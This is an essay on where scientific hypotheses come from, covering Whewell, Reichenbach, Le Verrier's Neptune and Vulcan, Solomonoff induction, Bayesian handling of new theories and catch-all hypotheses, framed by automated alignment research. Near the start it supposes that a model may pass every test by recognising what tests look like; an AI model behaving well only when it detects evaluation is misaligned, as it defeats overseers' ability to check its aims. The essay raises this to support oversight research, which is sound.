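# Where new hypotheses come from and why it matters for automated alignment research

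## What does it mean to ask where a hypothesis comes from?

A hypothesis is a proposed answer to an unsettled question, such as that an unseen planet is pulling on a known one, or that a particular microbe causes a disease. Most of the visible work of science is testing and refining hypotheses, but somebody has to think of each one first. Philosophers have long disagreed over whether there is anything useful to say about that step. Some have held that a new idea is a flash of insight for which no rules exist. Others regard it as a kind of reasoning that people could describe, and perhaps teach or program into a machine.

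That last possibility now matters in practice for artificial intelligence. Alignment research is work on making AI systems act as intended and checking whether they do. In automated alignment research, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little human help) propose the ideas, run the experiments and interpret the results. The overseer is the person or group that decides whether to accept the agents' work.

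More than one hypothesis can explain why a model behaves well in every test. The model may have the aims its developer wanted, or it may have learned what tests look like. If nobody thinks of the right hypothesis, testing the others can at best show that they are wrong. This raises the questions of whether AI systems can produce the hypotheses that alignment needs, and whether people can judge those hypotheses, including ones they could not have thought of themselves.

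### Generation, pursuit and justification

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Scientific Discovery* points out that people use "discovery" both for the moment of insight and for successful inquiry as a whole. Separating three stages is clearer. Generation is when someone first forms a hypothesis. Pursuit is developing it, which involves deciding whether it deserves the time and money. Justification is assessing whether the evidence is good enough to accept it. In practice the stages overlap, since scientists often reshape a hypothesis while testing it.

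Pursuit is the least familiar of these. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, draw on the philosopher Larry Laudan's distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it. They use the philosopher Peter Achinstein's definition of pursuit, which includes formulating a hypothesis precisely, relating it to other hypotheses, applying it to new areas, and drawing out its consequences and testing them. Pursuit in this sense does not include taking a position on whether the hypothesis is true, or even probable.

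Judging whether a hypothesis is worth pursuing requires different standards from judging whether it is true. A resemblance to some problem that scientists have already solved is weak evidence that a hypothesis is true, but it may be a good reason to spend a month working on it. Two incompatible hypotheses can both deserve work, even though they can't both be true. The effort needed to test a hypothesis also affects whether it is worth pursuing, but not whether it is true. Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher and logician, complained that hypotheses arrive in "an overwhelming flood" while checking each one is "so very costly in time, energy, and money". Duerr and Fischer build on this by comparing research projects by the knowledge one can expect from them and the effort they take. Their example of a strong case for pursuit is the search for the Higgs boson at the Large Hadron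 Collider, where physicists expected to learn a great deal whether they found the particle or ruled it out.

### Why philosophers left generation to psychology

Early modern writers on method treated the way a claim was generated as part of its justification. Francis Bacon told investigators to collect facts in tables of where a property is present and where it is absent, evaluate the tables, and refine the result by further trials. Bacon, Descartes and Newton all claimed to have methods of this general kind, and according to Nickles's *Discovery, logic of* (1998), having reached a claim by the correct method was also the strongest justification one could offer for it. By the middle of the nineteenth century, this approach was giving way to proposing a hypothesis by any means and then testing its consequences. The change was gradual. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, eighteenth-century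 authors already tested hypotheses by their consequences, and their predecessors did not expect certainty from their methods.

In 1840, the English historian and philosopher of science William Whewell gave the best-known description of the moment a hypothesis is generated. He wrote that every discovery begins with "some happy thought, of which we cannot trace the origin", and that no maxims reliably lead to such thoughts. He thought discovery also required two further steps. In the first, which he called colligation, the scientist binds the known facts together under the new idea, going back and forth between clarifying the idea and making the facts more exact. In the second, verification, the scientist checks that the result explains the data in hand, predicts new phenomena and, ideally, extends to phenomena of other kinds.

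Whewell did not regard the happy thought as luck either. He compared the observation that prompts it to a spark that sets off a gun already loaded and pointed. He conceded that advances usually require "some boldness and license in guessing", but added that all the guesses of Johannes Kepler, who found the laws of planetary motion, were governed by a settled conviction that some numerical or geometrical relation must connect the planets' times, distances and velocities. Snyder (2022), in *Discoverers' Induction*, argues on such grounds that commentators have misread Whewell as a philosopher of guess-and-test, when he had an inductive method of his own. If she is right, Whewell gives less support than people often assume to the view that generation is beyond analysis.

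The standard vocabulary comes from the German philosopher Hans Reichenbach. In *Experience and Prediction*, Reichenbach (1938) observed that actual thinking is vague and fluctuating and skips steps that a complete argument would need. Epistemology, the theory of knowledge, therefore cannot be logically complete and also describe what goes on in a scientist's head. He left the real process to psychology and argued that epistemology studies a "rational reconstruction" of it, which replaces the real steps with justifiable ones that lead from the same starting point to the same conclusion. He used a theorem to illustrate the distinction. Finding the theorem belongs to the context of discovery, and presenting it to the public comes close to what he meant by the context of justification.

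Later philosophers used this to mark the limits of their own subject, for several reasons. One was that no mechanical procedure turns data into new theories, an objection that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates with Karl Popper, who left the question of how ideas occur to people to empirical psychology. Another was that philosophy of science sets norms, and it makes little sense to set norms for an event that nobody controls. A third was that a hypothesis's origin has no bearing on its merit, so one that came to someone in a dream has to pass the same tests as one that took years of calculation.

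The point about merit is plausible for final acceptance, but it leaves open whether some ways of looking for hypotheses are better than others. The absence of a mechanical procedure doesn't settle that question either. Chess players have no practical recipe for winning every game, but they can still play well or badly. Philosophers who returned to the subject from the 1970s onward mostly argued in a similar way that the search for hypotheses can be improved even though no method guarantees a correct one. The division into two contexts also has no obvious place for pursuit, which concerns decisions about what to work on. People make these decisions before most of the evidence is in, yet they can give reasons for them and criticise them.

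### Neptune, Vulcan and the orbit of Mercury

Two problems in astronomy, which one man tried to solve in the same way, make the difference between the stages concrete.

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781. By the early nineteenth century it was clear that the planet did not keep to its predicted path, even after astronomers allowed for the pull of Jupiter and Saturn. *The contrivance of Neptune* (Krajnović, 2016) lists the proposed explanations: errors in the older observations, a collision with a comet, a medium slowing the planet down, a massive moon, a failure of Newton's law of gravity at great distances, and an unseen planet further out. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier complained that people proposing such explanations had simply followed "the inclination of their imagination" and offered nothing in support (quoted in *The advance of Mercury's perihelion*, Berche and Medina,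 2024).

The idea of another planet was thus already in circulation, and Le Verrier mostly pursued it. He recalculated the effects of Jupiter and Saturn, rechecked the old observations, and found a remaining discrepancy too large to be observational error. *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (Laskar, 2017) follows the next steps through Le Verrier's own reports. Le Verrier argued against the resisting medium, the moon and the comet. He would consider changing the law of gravity only as a last resort, because earlier attempts to blame the law had always failed on closer study. That left a body acting on Uranus slowly and continuously. To start the calculation, he assumed that this body moved in the plane of the Earth's orbit at twice Uranus's distance from the Sun, a figure he took from a rule of thumb about the spacing of planets. He then worked backwards from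 the errors in Uranus's position to where the planet should be.

Astronomers admired the result, but few were eager to search. In England, James Challis, the director of the Cambridge Observatory, began a search in July 1846 and recorded the planet three times without recognising it. Le Verrier finally wrote to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory. Galle received the letter on 23 September 1846, and that night he and a student, Heinrich d'Arrest, found Neptune by spotting an object that was not on a new star chart. It lay 52 arcminutes, a little under one degree, from the predicted position. But Le Verrier had overestimated the planet's average distance from the Sun. He had put it at about 36 times the Earth's and declared that it could not be less than 35, when it is about 30.

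In 1859 Le Verrier reported a comparable problem with Mercury. The point of Mercury's orbit nearest the Sun, its perihelion, slowly moves around the Sun. In the figures that Berche and Medina reproduce, the observed movement is 5,599.74 arcseconds (1/3,600 of a degree each) per century. A slow wobble of the Earth's axis accounts for 5,025.6 arcseconds and the pull of the other planets for about 531.5, which leaves roughly 43 unexplained. Le Verrier's own estimate of the remainder was 38 arcseconds, and Simon Newcomb raised it to 42.95 in 1882, according to *Empirical Foundations of Relativistic Gravity*.

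Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter, this time a planet or a group of small bodies inside Mercury's orbit. Later that year an amateur, Edmond Lescarbault, wrote to him that he had seen a dark spot cross the Sun. Le Verrier questioned him in person and in January 1860 announced a new planet, Vulcan. Other observers, including two experienced American astronomers, also reported sightings, but none of the reports was confirmed, and photographic searches at three eclipses between 1901 and 1908 found no planet. According to a calculation in *Vulcan and anomalous displacement of Mercury's perihelion* (2022), a single planet producing the whole effect would need 1.6 times Mercury's mass, and people could have seen it, possibly since antiquity.

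The other option was to alter the law of gravity. In Newton's law, the force falls off with the square of the distance. The astronomer Asaph Hall showed that changing the exponent from 2 to 2.00000016 would produce Mercury's extra movement, but Berche and Medina explain that the same exponent gave wrong results for other planets. The explanation that worked came out of a larger project, Albert Einstein's search for a theory of gravitation compatible with relativity. He hoped as early as 1907 that such a theory would account for Mercury. In 1913 he and his friend Michele Besso calculated that a draft of the theory yielded only 18 of the 43 arcseconds, as *Excerpts from How Einstein Found His Field Equations* (2021) recounts. Einstein kept developing his ideas anyway. On 18 November 1915, according to *The Einstein-Besso Manuscript*, he presented a calculation that yielded all 43 arcseconds,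 using his new general theory of relativity, in which gravity is a curvature of space and time.

Le Verrier reasoned the same way about Uranus and Mercury, inferring an unseen body because it would explain an irregular orbit. By 1859 this kind of inference had already led to the discovery of Neptune, so astronomers had good reason to look for Vulcan. Le Verrier made an error of justification when he treated the planet as found on the strength of one amateur's observation. This fits Nyrup's argument, in a doctoral thesis at Durham University, that the explanatory power of a hypothesis is mainly a reason to pursue it, and much less a reason to accept it.

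The two cases also differ in whether anyone had generated the correct hypothesis. Astronomers were already discussing it in 1846, but in 1859 the closest they had was a general type of answer, "some change to the law of gravity." General relativity was more than fifty years away, and the version people could write down, Hall's exponent, was wrong. Choosing more carefully among the available candidates would not have produced the right one.

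### Three accounts

Philosophers and cognitive scientists have three main accounts of how a reasoner comes by a new hypothesis.

On the Bayesian account, a reasoner has a hypothesis space, the set of hypotheses it can represent and assign a probability to. Evidence shifts probability among these hypotheses. So a hypothesis that seems new was already in that space, and the reasoner has only now worked it out or come to find it probable.

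The abductive account goes back to Peirce, and the American philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson revived it in the 1950s. On this account, one starts from a surprising fact and infers a hypothesis that would make it unsurprising. Le Verrier's step from the motion of Uranus to an unseen planet is a natural example, as is his step from the motion of Mercury to Vulcan.

Popper argued that knowledge grows through conjecture and refutation, in which people make bold guesses and then try to show that those guesses are false. In his view, it does not matter where a guess came from, as long as it is open to criticism and somebody criticises it.

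## How does a Bayesian reasoner get its hypotheses?

The Bayesian account starts from a rule for changing one's mind. A reasoner gives each hypothesis h a prior, its probability before a piece of evidence d comes in. The likelihood is the probability that h gives to d. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the probability of h once the reasoner has taken d into account:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) ÷ [the sum of P(d | h′) × P(h′) over every hypothesis h′ in the space]

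Dividing by the sum makes the posteriors add up to one.

Suppose an astronomer in 1900 is considering three explanations for the extra movement of Mercury's perihelion. Photographs taken during an eclipse then show no planet near the Sun. The calculation below uses invented numbers.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of "no planet in the photographs" | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
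| One unseen planet | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| A swarm of small bodies | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Gravity falls off slightly faster than the square of distance | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The products add up to 0.40, and dividing each by 0.40 gives the last column. The planet hypothesis drops from favourite to last, as it should. But the correct explanation, general relativity, isn't in the table. If the astronomer had listed it with a prior of zero, its product would be zero however well it predicted the evidence, and its probability would stay at zero after every later observation. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) remark in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that a hypothesis with zero weight "could equally well be dropped". Leaving general relativity off the list has the same effect, unless the astronomer has reserved some probability for a catch-all, the hypothesis that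 none of the listed theories is true.

The posteriors also don't show when every listed hypothesis is bad. If the next observation has a probability of one in a thousand under each of the three, all the products shrink by the same factor, the division cancels it, and the posteriors don't change. The tiny sum suggests that something is missing, but Bayes' rule uses it only for rescaling. Norton, in *Challenges to Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, describes this way of learning as "refute and rescale".

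A hypothesis can also have a prior of zero by accident. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) discusses a reasoner who wants to know what fraction of ravens are black and spreads probability evenly over all values from 0 to 1. "All ravens are black" is then a single point on a continuous range, so its probability is zero, and no number of black ravens can raise it. Even if the population is finite, the probability can stay low. After seeing 1,000 black ravens out of a million, this reasoner gives a probability of only about 0.1% to all of them being black. If half the prior is instead placed on "all ravens are black", the same 1,000 ravens raise its probability to about 99.9%, but somebody has to decide in advance to treat that value differently from the rest.

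For a Bayesian, then, asking where a hypothesis comes from means asking how it got into the space with a prior above zero.

### Putting everything in at the start

The most radical answer is that every hypothesis was there all along. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior over everything a computer could compute. The evidence so far is a string of zeros and ones, and a hypothesis is a program that prints such strings. The programs run on a universal machine, one that can imitate any other computer. Each program has the weight 2^(−length), with its length measured in bits, so one extra bit halves the weight. The prior probability of a string x is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x:

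M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over the shortest-form programs p that print x and then anything at all

"Shortest-form" means that the sum leaves out programs that only add unused bits to the end of another program. One can picture M(x) as the chance that the machine outputs x when it is fed coin flips instead of a program. To predict the probability that the next bit is a 1, the reasoner divides M(x followed by 1) by M(x).

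*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) illustrates this with a string of ten zeros. A two-line program that prints zeros forever fits the string, and so does a longer one that prints ten zeros and then ones. If the short program took 20 bits and the long one 35, the short one would have 2^15, or 32,768, times the weight, and the reasoner would confidently expect another zero. If a one appeared instead, the short program would be ruled out and the longer one would gain weight.

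Nobody discovers a new hypothesis in this process. Hutter says that the class contains all hypotheses from the beginning, "including yet unknown or unnamed ones". His example is Mercury's perihelion and general relativity. On this view, a program for computing orbits by Einstein's theory already had its weight in 1859, and the evidence only had to rule out shorter programs.

Let K be the length in bits of the shortest description of the process that generates the data. Hutter shows that the reasoner's total expected error, measured as a squared distance between its predictions and the true probabilities, never exceeds K × ln 2, however long the observations go on. For a process that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the limit is about 693.

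No one can calculate this prior. Doing so would require knowing which programs print the data, and some programs run forever without printing another bit. No general method can tell those apart from programs that are slow. Neth describes the usual remedy, which is to search for a fixed time and use the shortest programs found. A longer search gives a better approximation.

But any approximation that a computer can run brings the zero-prior problem back. Neth relies on an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable predictor that assigns probabilities to strings, we can build a sequence by finding which bit it rates as more probable at each step and writing down the other one. A computer can produce this sequence by running the predictor and reversing its output. The predictor gives each new bit a probability of at most one half, so the probability of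 the whole sequence shrinks towards zero as it gets longer. Every usable reasoner of this kind therefore gives zero probability to at least one pattern that a simple machine could produce.

Program length also depends on the programming language. Hutter (2009) illustrates this in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* with a version of a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. "All emeralds are green" looks simpler than "all emeralds found until 2020 are green, and after that they are blue". But in a language with a basic word "grue" for "green until 2020 and blue thereafter", the second hypothesis is "all emeralds are grue", and "green" needs the longer definition. Similarly, in the example of the ten zeros, "ten zeros, then ones" is the shorter program on a suitably odd machine.

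The usual defence is that the choice of language matters less as data accumulate. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) bounds the effect. Switching languages can lower a hypothesis's weight by at most a factor of 2^L, where L is the length in bits of the translator, the code that lets one language run programs written in the other. This factor doesn't grow with the data, so reasoners with different languages almost surely end up agreeing. The effect can still be enormous at the start, since a translator of only 100 bits allows a factor of about 10^30. Hutter accepts that predictions from short strings can be arbitrary, and suggests feeding the reasoner all existing scientific knowledge first.

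Neth's main objection is that one can't use both this defence and the one about approximation. The proof that reasoners converge applies to the exact priors, which nobody can compute. Two computable approximations may give zero probability to different sequences, and then nothing guarantees that they will agree. They can even disagree more as they share more evidence. I find it hard to see a way around this for anyone who wants a prior that is both usable and universal.

 

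Even as an ideal, Solomonoff's prior leaves out what a scientist would call discovery. It assigns a weight to every program but does not specify which ones to examine first.

### Building hypotheses from parts

In *Theory learning as stochastic search in the language of thought*, the cognitive scientists Ullman, Goodman and Tenenbaum (2012) try to explain how children arrive at theories of the world around them. They observe that an ideal learner has the whole hypothesis space from the start and only moves probability around in it, while a child has to construct a theory piece by piece.

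The running example is a child with a bag of metal objects that all look alike. Some are magnets, some are merely magnetic (like plain iron), and the rest are neither. Magnets interact with each other and with merely magnetic objects, but merely magnetic objects don't interact with each other. The child sees only which pairs interact. She can't state the laws of interaction without the concept of a magnet, which only makes sense through those laws.

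Ullman and colleagues write theories in a simple logical "language of thought" whose symbols combine into laws. A grammar generates the laws through a series of random choices. A theory's prior is the product of the probabilities of those choices, so theories that need fewer choices tend to have higher priors. The learner holds one theory at a time and improves it by repeating a single step.

Suppose the current theory has one law: objects of type f interact with other objects of type f. A step then goes like this.

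1. **Propose a change.** The program picks a part of the theory at random and regenerates it from the grammar. It might add the law "objects of type f interact with objects of type g". At this point g is a blank label with no meaning.
2. **Fill in the blanks.** An inner search assigns the labels to objects, reconsidering them one by one, until it finds an assignment that explains the observed interactions well. The objects labelled f may turn out to be the magnets, and those labelled g the magnetic objects.
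3. **Compare scores.** Each theory's score is its prior times its likelihood. Say the extra law makes the prior 50 times smaller, but the new theory makes the observations 1,000 times more probable. The new score is then 20 times the old one.
4. **Accept or reject.** The program always accepts a higher score. It accepts a lower one with a probability equal to the ratio of the scores, so it would make the reverse of this move one time in twenty.

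The full rule also corrects for moves that are easier to propose in one direction than in the other. Occasionally accepting a worse theory keeps the search from getting stuck on a theory that no small change can improve. The program becomes stricter over time by raising the ratio to a growing power. At a power of two, it accepts the one-in-twenty move only one time in 400. This method belongs to a family called Markov chain Monte Carlo, which statisticians use to approximate Bayesian calculations that are too large to do exactly.

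With three magnets, five magnetic objects and two others, the program found the correct theory or an equivalent one in 50 of 70 runs, and part of it in the other 20. Most often, it first grouped magnets and magnetic objects together, then separated them when it found the further laws. In a second test, the program had to learn how categories inherit properties, as when a canary breathes because it is a bird and birds are animals. It found both missing laws in 52 of 60 runs and one of them in the other eight.

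The blank labels are a reply to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who doubted that anyone can learn a genuinely new concept and concluded that most concepts must be innate. In the magnet runs, the label "magnet" got its meaning from its role in a successful law, not from a definition in terms of concepts the program already had. This answers one version of Fodor's worry, but the search had a good deal of help from templates in the grammar, which are ready-made forms of law that the program could fill in. One template is "X is related to Y if X is related to Z and Z is related to Y", and both of the missing inheritance laws have exactly this form. Another has the form of the law that links f and g in the magnet example. Ullman and colleagues say the templates were crucial to finding theories in a reasonable time. They suggest that a learner could extract templates from laws that had worked before,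 but their program didn't do so.

### Sampling a few hypotheses at a time

The same kind of search can also explain why people overlook hypotheses. *Where do hypotheses come from?* (Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman, 2017) notes that people's judgements are often close to Bayes' rule when an experimenter lists the hypotheses, but systematically wrong when people have to come up with the hypotheses themselves. Its historical example is Kepler, who worked for years with circular orbits because he had failed to generate the right hypothesis, an ellipse. He considered several other alternatives before he reached it, so a stubborn preference for circles doesn't explain the delay.

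In Dasgupta and colleagues' model, the mind moves through a huge space of hypotheses by the same propose-and-compare step. It judges the probability of a hypothesis by the share of steps spent on it. Over a very long run, these shares match the true posterior probabilities. But thinking takes time and effort, so people stop early, and their judgments then depend on where they started.

In a simulated medical diagnosis, eight diseases can occur in any combination, which gives 256 hypotheses. A patient has fever, nausea and fatigue, and the model estimates the probability that a gastrointestinal disease is the cause. Its estimate is higher when the question is worded as "food poisoning, stomach flu, or any other gastrointestinal disease", which means the same thing, because the search then starts at probable diseases and counts them. Naming gastroenteritis and stomach cancer instead lowers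 the estimate. These diseases explain the symptoms poorly, so the search readily leaves them and often ends up outside the gastrointestinal category. The model reproduces seven known biases in this way.

| Bias | What people do | Why a short search does the same |
|---|---|---|
| Subadditivity | Rate a category as more probable when the question names typical members | It starts at a probable member |
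| Superadditivity | Rate a category as less probable when the question names untypical members | It soon leaves an improbable member and finds rivals |
| Weak evidence effect | Rate an outcome as less probable after hearing evidence for a weak cause of it | The evidence makes it start at the weak cause |
| Dud alternative effect | Rate a hypothesis as more probable when the question names implausible rivals | It soon leaves the poor rivals, so rivals as a group get fewer steps |
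| Self-generation effect | Give their own hypotheses less probability than other people give the same ones | A search that had to find them also met alternatives on the way |
| Anchoring | Stay too close to a starting value, even an irrelevant one | Each proposal tends to be close to the last |
| The crowd within | Improve by averaging their own repeated guesses, but less than by averaging different people's | Each new guess starts where the last one ended |

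Dasgupta and colleagues compare this with a method that draws each hypothesis independently of earlier ones. That method can produce subadditivity, but not superadditivity or anchoring, which is some evidence that people move from one hypothesis to the next.

They then ran four online experiments. Participants imagined a friend who was looking at a scene and had named one object in it, such as a table. They estimated the probability that the scene also contained, for example, an object starting with C. Some saw only that question. Others saw a version that listed typical examples ("a chair, a computer, a curtain, or any other object starting with C") or untypical ones (a cannon, a cow and a canoe). Among 59 people, the typical lists raised the estimates and the untypical ones lowered them, as the model predicted.

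The second experiment, with 180 people, changed the friend's object while keeping the lists the same. A crosswalk, for example, is typical near a road but odd near a sink. Untypical lists again lowered the estimates, and which lists did so depended on the object, but typical lists no longer raised them. The last two experiments tested whether limiting how much people can think strengthens the biases. In the first, with 62 people, a limit of five seconds instead of twenty increased subadditivity but made no significant difference to superadditivity. In the second, with 69 people, having to remember three digits at the same time increased superadditivity but not subadditivity.

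The number of steps that best fitted the answers fell from 230 in the first two experiments to 170 under time pressure and 110 with the memory task. This is only indirect evidence that people sample less when they are rushed or distracted, because the researchers did not observe the steps. They estimated them together with the number of hidden objects in the scene, which also fell, from six to three to two. The evidence that the starting point matters is much better than the evidence about how many hypotheses people sample.

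The experiments are also quite different from Kepler's problem, because participants already knew what a chair and a canoe were and only had to bring them to mind. The results therefore bear on why people miss hypotheses they already have the concepts to form, and much less on how people form new concepts.

### Where do the building blocks come from?

One objection to all of these proposals is that the reasoner must start with something from which to build hypotheses. Solomonoff's reasoner needs a universal machine with certain basic operations. The magnet learner needs a grammar, templates and the observable relation "interacts". The diagnostic model needs a list of diseases and a measure of how close they are to each other. In *The Problem of New Theories*, Aronowitz argues that hierarchical models of the kind Tenenbaum favours address the learning of theories only by assuming that the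 thinker already has key knowledge. She adds that Bayesians generally don't try to treat the acquisition of theories as part of rationality.

A Bayesian can reply that every learner has to start with something. A reasoner with no primitives couldn't record an observation, let alone compare two explanations of it. Norton discusses an example from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap which shows that primitives alone aren't enough. Suppose a reasoner considers three objects, each of which may or may not have some property, and gives all eight combinations the same probability. Learning that two of the objects have the property leaves the probability that the third has it at one half, so this apparently neutral reasoner can never learn from examples. To make learning possible, Carnap had to give more probability to combinations in which the objects resemble each other. Psychology also offers some support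 for the view that learners start with something. Aronowitz describes the developmental psychologist Susan Carey's view that children begin with a few core systems, such as recognising objects and understanding other minds, and use them as rough first attempts at theories of new subjects.

This reply rebuts the demand that a theory of discovery should start from nothing. How much else it achieves depends on the language in which the learner states its theories. Ullman and colleagues admit that theirs is too limited to express all of a two-year-old's understanding of physics, and no amount of searching will find a theory that the learner can't state. A universal language can express every computable theory, but its primitives still determine which theories are short, and the rules for proposing changes determine which ones are close to the current theory.

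That can determine what a reasoner finds. Hall's small edit to Newton's law fitted Mercury's orbit, but Einstein's much larger change, in his 1913 draft theory, did not. A search that scored theories only on Mercury's orbit would have chosen Hall's law over Einstein's draft.

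## How should a Bayesian respond to a hypothesis they had never considered?

An astronomer who reads Einstein's work on Mercury in November 1915 may already have divided all their probability among older explanations. Bayes' rule moves probability between the hypotheses on a list but has no step for adding one. The philosopher Clark Glymour raised this difficulty in 1980, and philosophers now call it the problem of new theories. When someone considers a possibility for the first time, as the astronomer does, they call the change "awareness growth".

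One response is to deny that an ideal reasoner could meet a hypothesis it had never considered. Solomonoff's reasoner, for example, starts with every computable hypothesis. Aronowitz quotes Glymour's version of this reply, that "an ideal Bayesian would never suffer the embarrassment of a novel theory". Glymour answered that Bayesians also want to explain how scientists argue, and even the best scientists meet theories they had not thought of. Another response is to apply Bayes' rule only between scientific revolutions, while the list of theories stays the same. The philosopher John Earman objected that if every addition to the list counts as a revolution, revolutions "occur with monotonous frequency" and Bayes' rule hardly ever applies.

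Glymour paired this with the problem of old evidence. By 1915 astronomers had known about Mercury's unexplained 43 arcseconds for decades. Someone who is certain of a piece of evidence E gives it a probability of one, and it then also has a probability of one under every hypothesis that this person takes seriously. Bayes' rule becomes

P(h | E) = 1 × P(h) ÷ 1 = P(h)

so the 43 arcseconds can't make general relativity any more probable. Yet Einstein's calculation looks like excellent evidence for his theory.

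The philosopher Daniel Garber replied in 1983 that the new information in such cases is that the theory implies the old evidence. Physicists in 1915 already knew the size of the shift in Mercury's orbit, but they didn't know that general relativity implies it. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, are sympathetic to this approach but point out that it works only if the theory already has a probability that the discovery can raise. A Bayesian therefore has to add general relativity to the hypotheses under consideration, and give it a probability, before asking how much the shift supports it.

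### Splitting a possibility and adding one

*Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, by Steele and Stefánsson, uses the example of someone going to the cinema without knowing what is on. They think the film will be French or German, and a thriller or a comedy, which makes four combinations. If it then occurs to them that the language might be easy or hard to follow, each combination splits in two, making eight. Steele and Stefánsson call this refinement. If the filmgoer instead realises that the film could be a drama, they have found a possibility outside the original list. This is expansion, and it raises the number of combinations from four to six.

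Refinement looks easier than expansion. If "French thriller" had a probability of 0.2, we can divide that 0.2 between its easy and hard versions without changing any other probability. In an expansion, the new possibility's probability has to come from somewhere else. General relativity is an expansion for an astronomer who has considered only unseen matter near the Sun.

In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony suggested including a catch-all hypothesis on the list from the beginning. A new theory is then part of the catch-all, and the reasoner takes its probability from there, so adding the theory is a refinement of the list rather than an expansion. Earman called this "shaving off" and worried that the catch-all's probability would keep shrinking until new theories had no real chance. He also thought it poorly described scientific revolutions that bring in radically new theories.

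The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule, known as reverse Bayesianism, that doesn't depend on a catch-all. When evidence eliminates some possibilities, a Bayesian keeps the ratios between the probabilities of those that remain. Karni and Vierø's reasoner also keeps the ratios when possibilities are added. For any two incompatible hypotheses A and B that were already on the list,

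P_new(A) ÷ P_new(B) = P_old(A) ÷ P_old(B)

If the filmgoer thought German was twice as probable as French, German should still be twice as probable as French after drama is added to the list. The rule doesn't determine how much probability drama should get.

Wenmackers and Romeijn combine the catch-all with fixed ratios in what they call open-minded Bayesianism. In their example, a food inspector orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests them for salmonella. She expects 1% of dishes to be infected if the kitchen takes the required precautions, and 20% if it doesn't. All five tests are positive. The probability of this is one in ten billion for a careful kitchen and one in 3,125 for a careless one, so if she started with equal priors, she should now be almost certain that the kitchen is careless. But both probabilities are tiny, and it occurs to her that the test strips may be contaminated,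 in which case every test would be positive. If she gives contamination the same prior as the other two hypotheses, the results she already has make it 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen.

In the version that Wenmackers and Romeijn prefer, the inspector normally ignores the catch-all and calculates as if one of the listed hypotheses were true. When she thinks of a new one, she goes back to her priors, takes a prior for it out of the catch-all, updates on all the old evidence, and rescales. Like Shimony, they don't give the catch-all a definite probability. This is also their answer to Earman, since a catch-all of unspecified probability can't run low. The drawback is that all her probabilities are conditional on the truth being somewhere on her list.

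### A worked case

We can apply the same procedure to Mercury, again with invented numbers. An astronomer gives a prior of 0.6 to a single unseen planet, 0.3 to a swarm of small bodies, and 0.1 to the catch-all. (For simplicity, the example leaves out Hall's modified law of gravity.) The evidence, already known to astronomers, is the 43 arcseconds and the failure to photograph a planet. Then the astronomer hears about general relativity and moves 0.04 from the catch-all to the new theory.

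| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of the known evidence | Prior × likelihood | Posterior, setting the catch-all aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unseen planet | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.060 | 0.38 |
| A swarm of small bodies | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.060 | 0.38 |
| General relativity | 0.04 | 0.9 | 0.036 | 0.23 |
| Remaining catch-all | 0.06 | unknown | – | – |

Before hearing of general relativity, the astronomer assigned a probability of 0.5 each to the planet and the swarm. Both have since dropped to 0.38, although nobody has made a new observation, and the ratio between them is still one to one. The old evidence raised the probability of general relativity from 0.04 to 0.23.

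General relativity's final probability depends heavily on the size of the slice. If the slice is 0.01 instead of 0.04, the final probability is about 0.07, and if it is 0.09, the final probability is 0.40. The astronomer also has to choose this number after seeing how well the theory fits. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept that such priors are retroactive, and suggest basing them on objective information when it is available, such as how often similar hypotheses have been true.

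The table leaves out the remaining catch-all because it has no clear likelihood. Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, explains why with two examples. If the hypothesis is that Mary is pregnant, the catch-all is that she isn't, and the likelihood of a positive pregnancy test under the catch-all is the test's false positive rate. But if the hypothesis is the Standard Model of particle physics, the catch-all includes every rival theory that nobody has written down. To calculate the likelihood of an observation at the Large Hadron Collider under that catch-all, physicists would need to know what those unwritten theories predict.

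In the Mercury example, the unknown likelihood could be anything from 0 to 1, and the posteriors change with it.

| Likelihood under the remaining catch-all | One planet | Swarm | General relativity | Catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.28 |

The astronomer can say that general relativity is 0.6 times as probable as a single planet, because that ratio is the same in every row. The overall probability of general relativity remains unsettled, and a larger catch-all would widen its range.

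Romanovskiy mentions one way to fill the gap, which the philosopher Michael Strevens raised and quickly dismissed. It gives the catch-all the average likelihood of the listed hypotheses. In the Mercury example, that average was 0.15 before general relativity appeared, so the whole catch-all would have contributed 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015 to the sum. The slice that became general relativity contributes 0.036 by itself, so the average was far too low. The astronomer could only find this out by learning of general relativity.

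### Should the old ratios stay the same?

In the Mercury example it seems reasonable that the planet and the swarm lose probability in proportion. Steele and Stefánsson argue that this isn't always so. Suppose a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He becomes convinced that they are having an affair and aren't just good friends. Then somebody suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday, which hadn't occurred to him. An affair becomes less probable relative to friendship, because good friends would plan a party together. He has changed the ratio between two old hypotheses without being irrational.

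Refinement can have the same effect. Suppose the filmgoer thinks the cinema's owner is rather simple-minded. When the filmgoer realises that films differ in how difficult their language is, they expect the language in tonight's film to be easy. If they associate easy language with thrillers, they will now consider a thriller more probable relative to a comedy.

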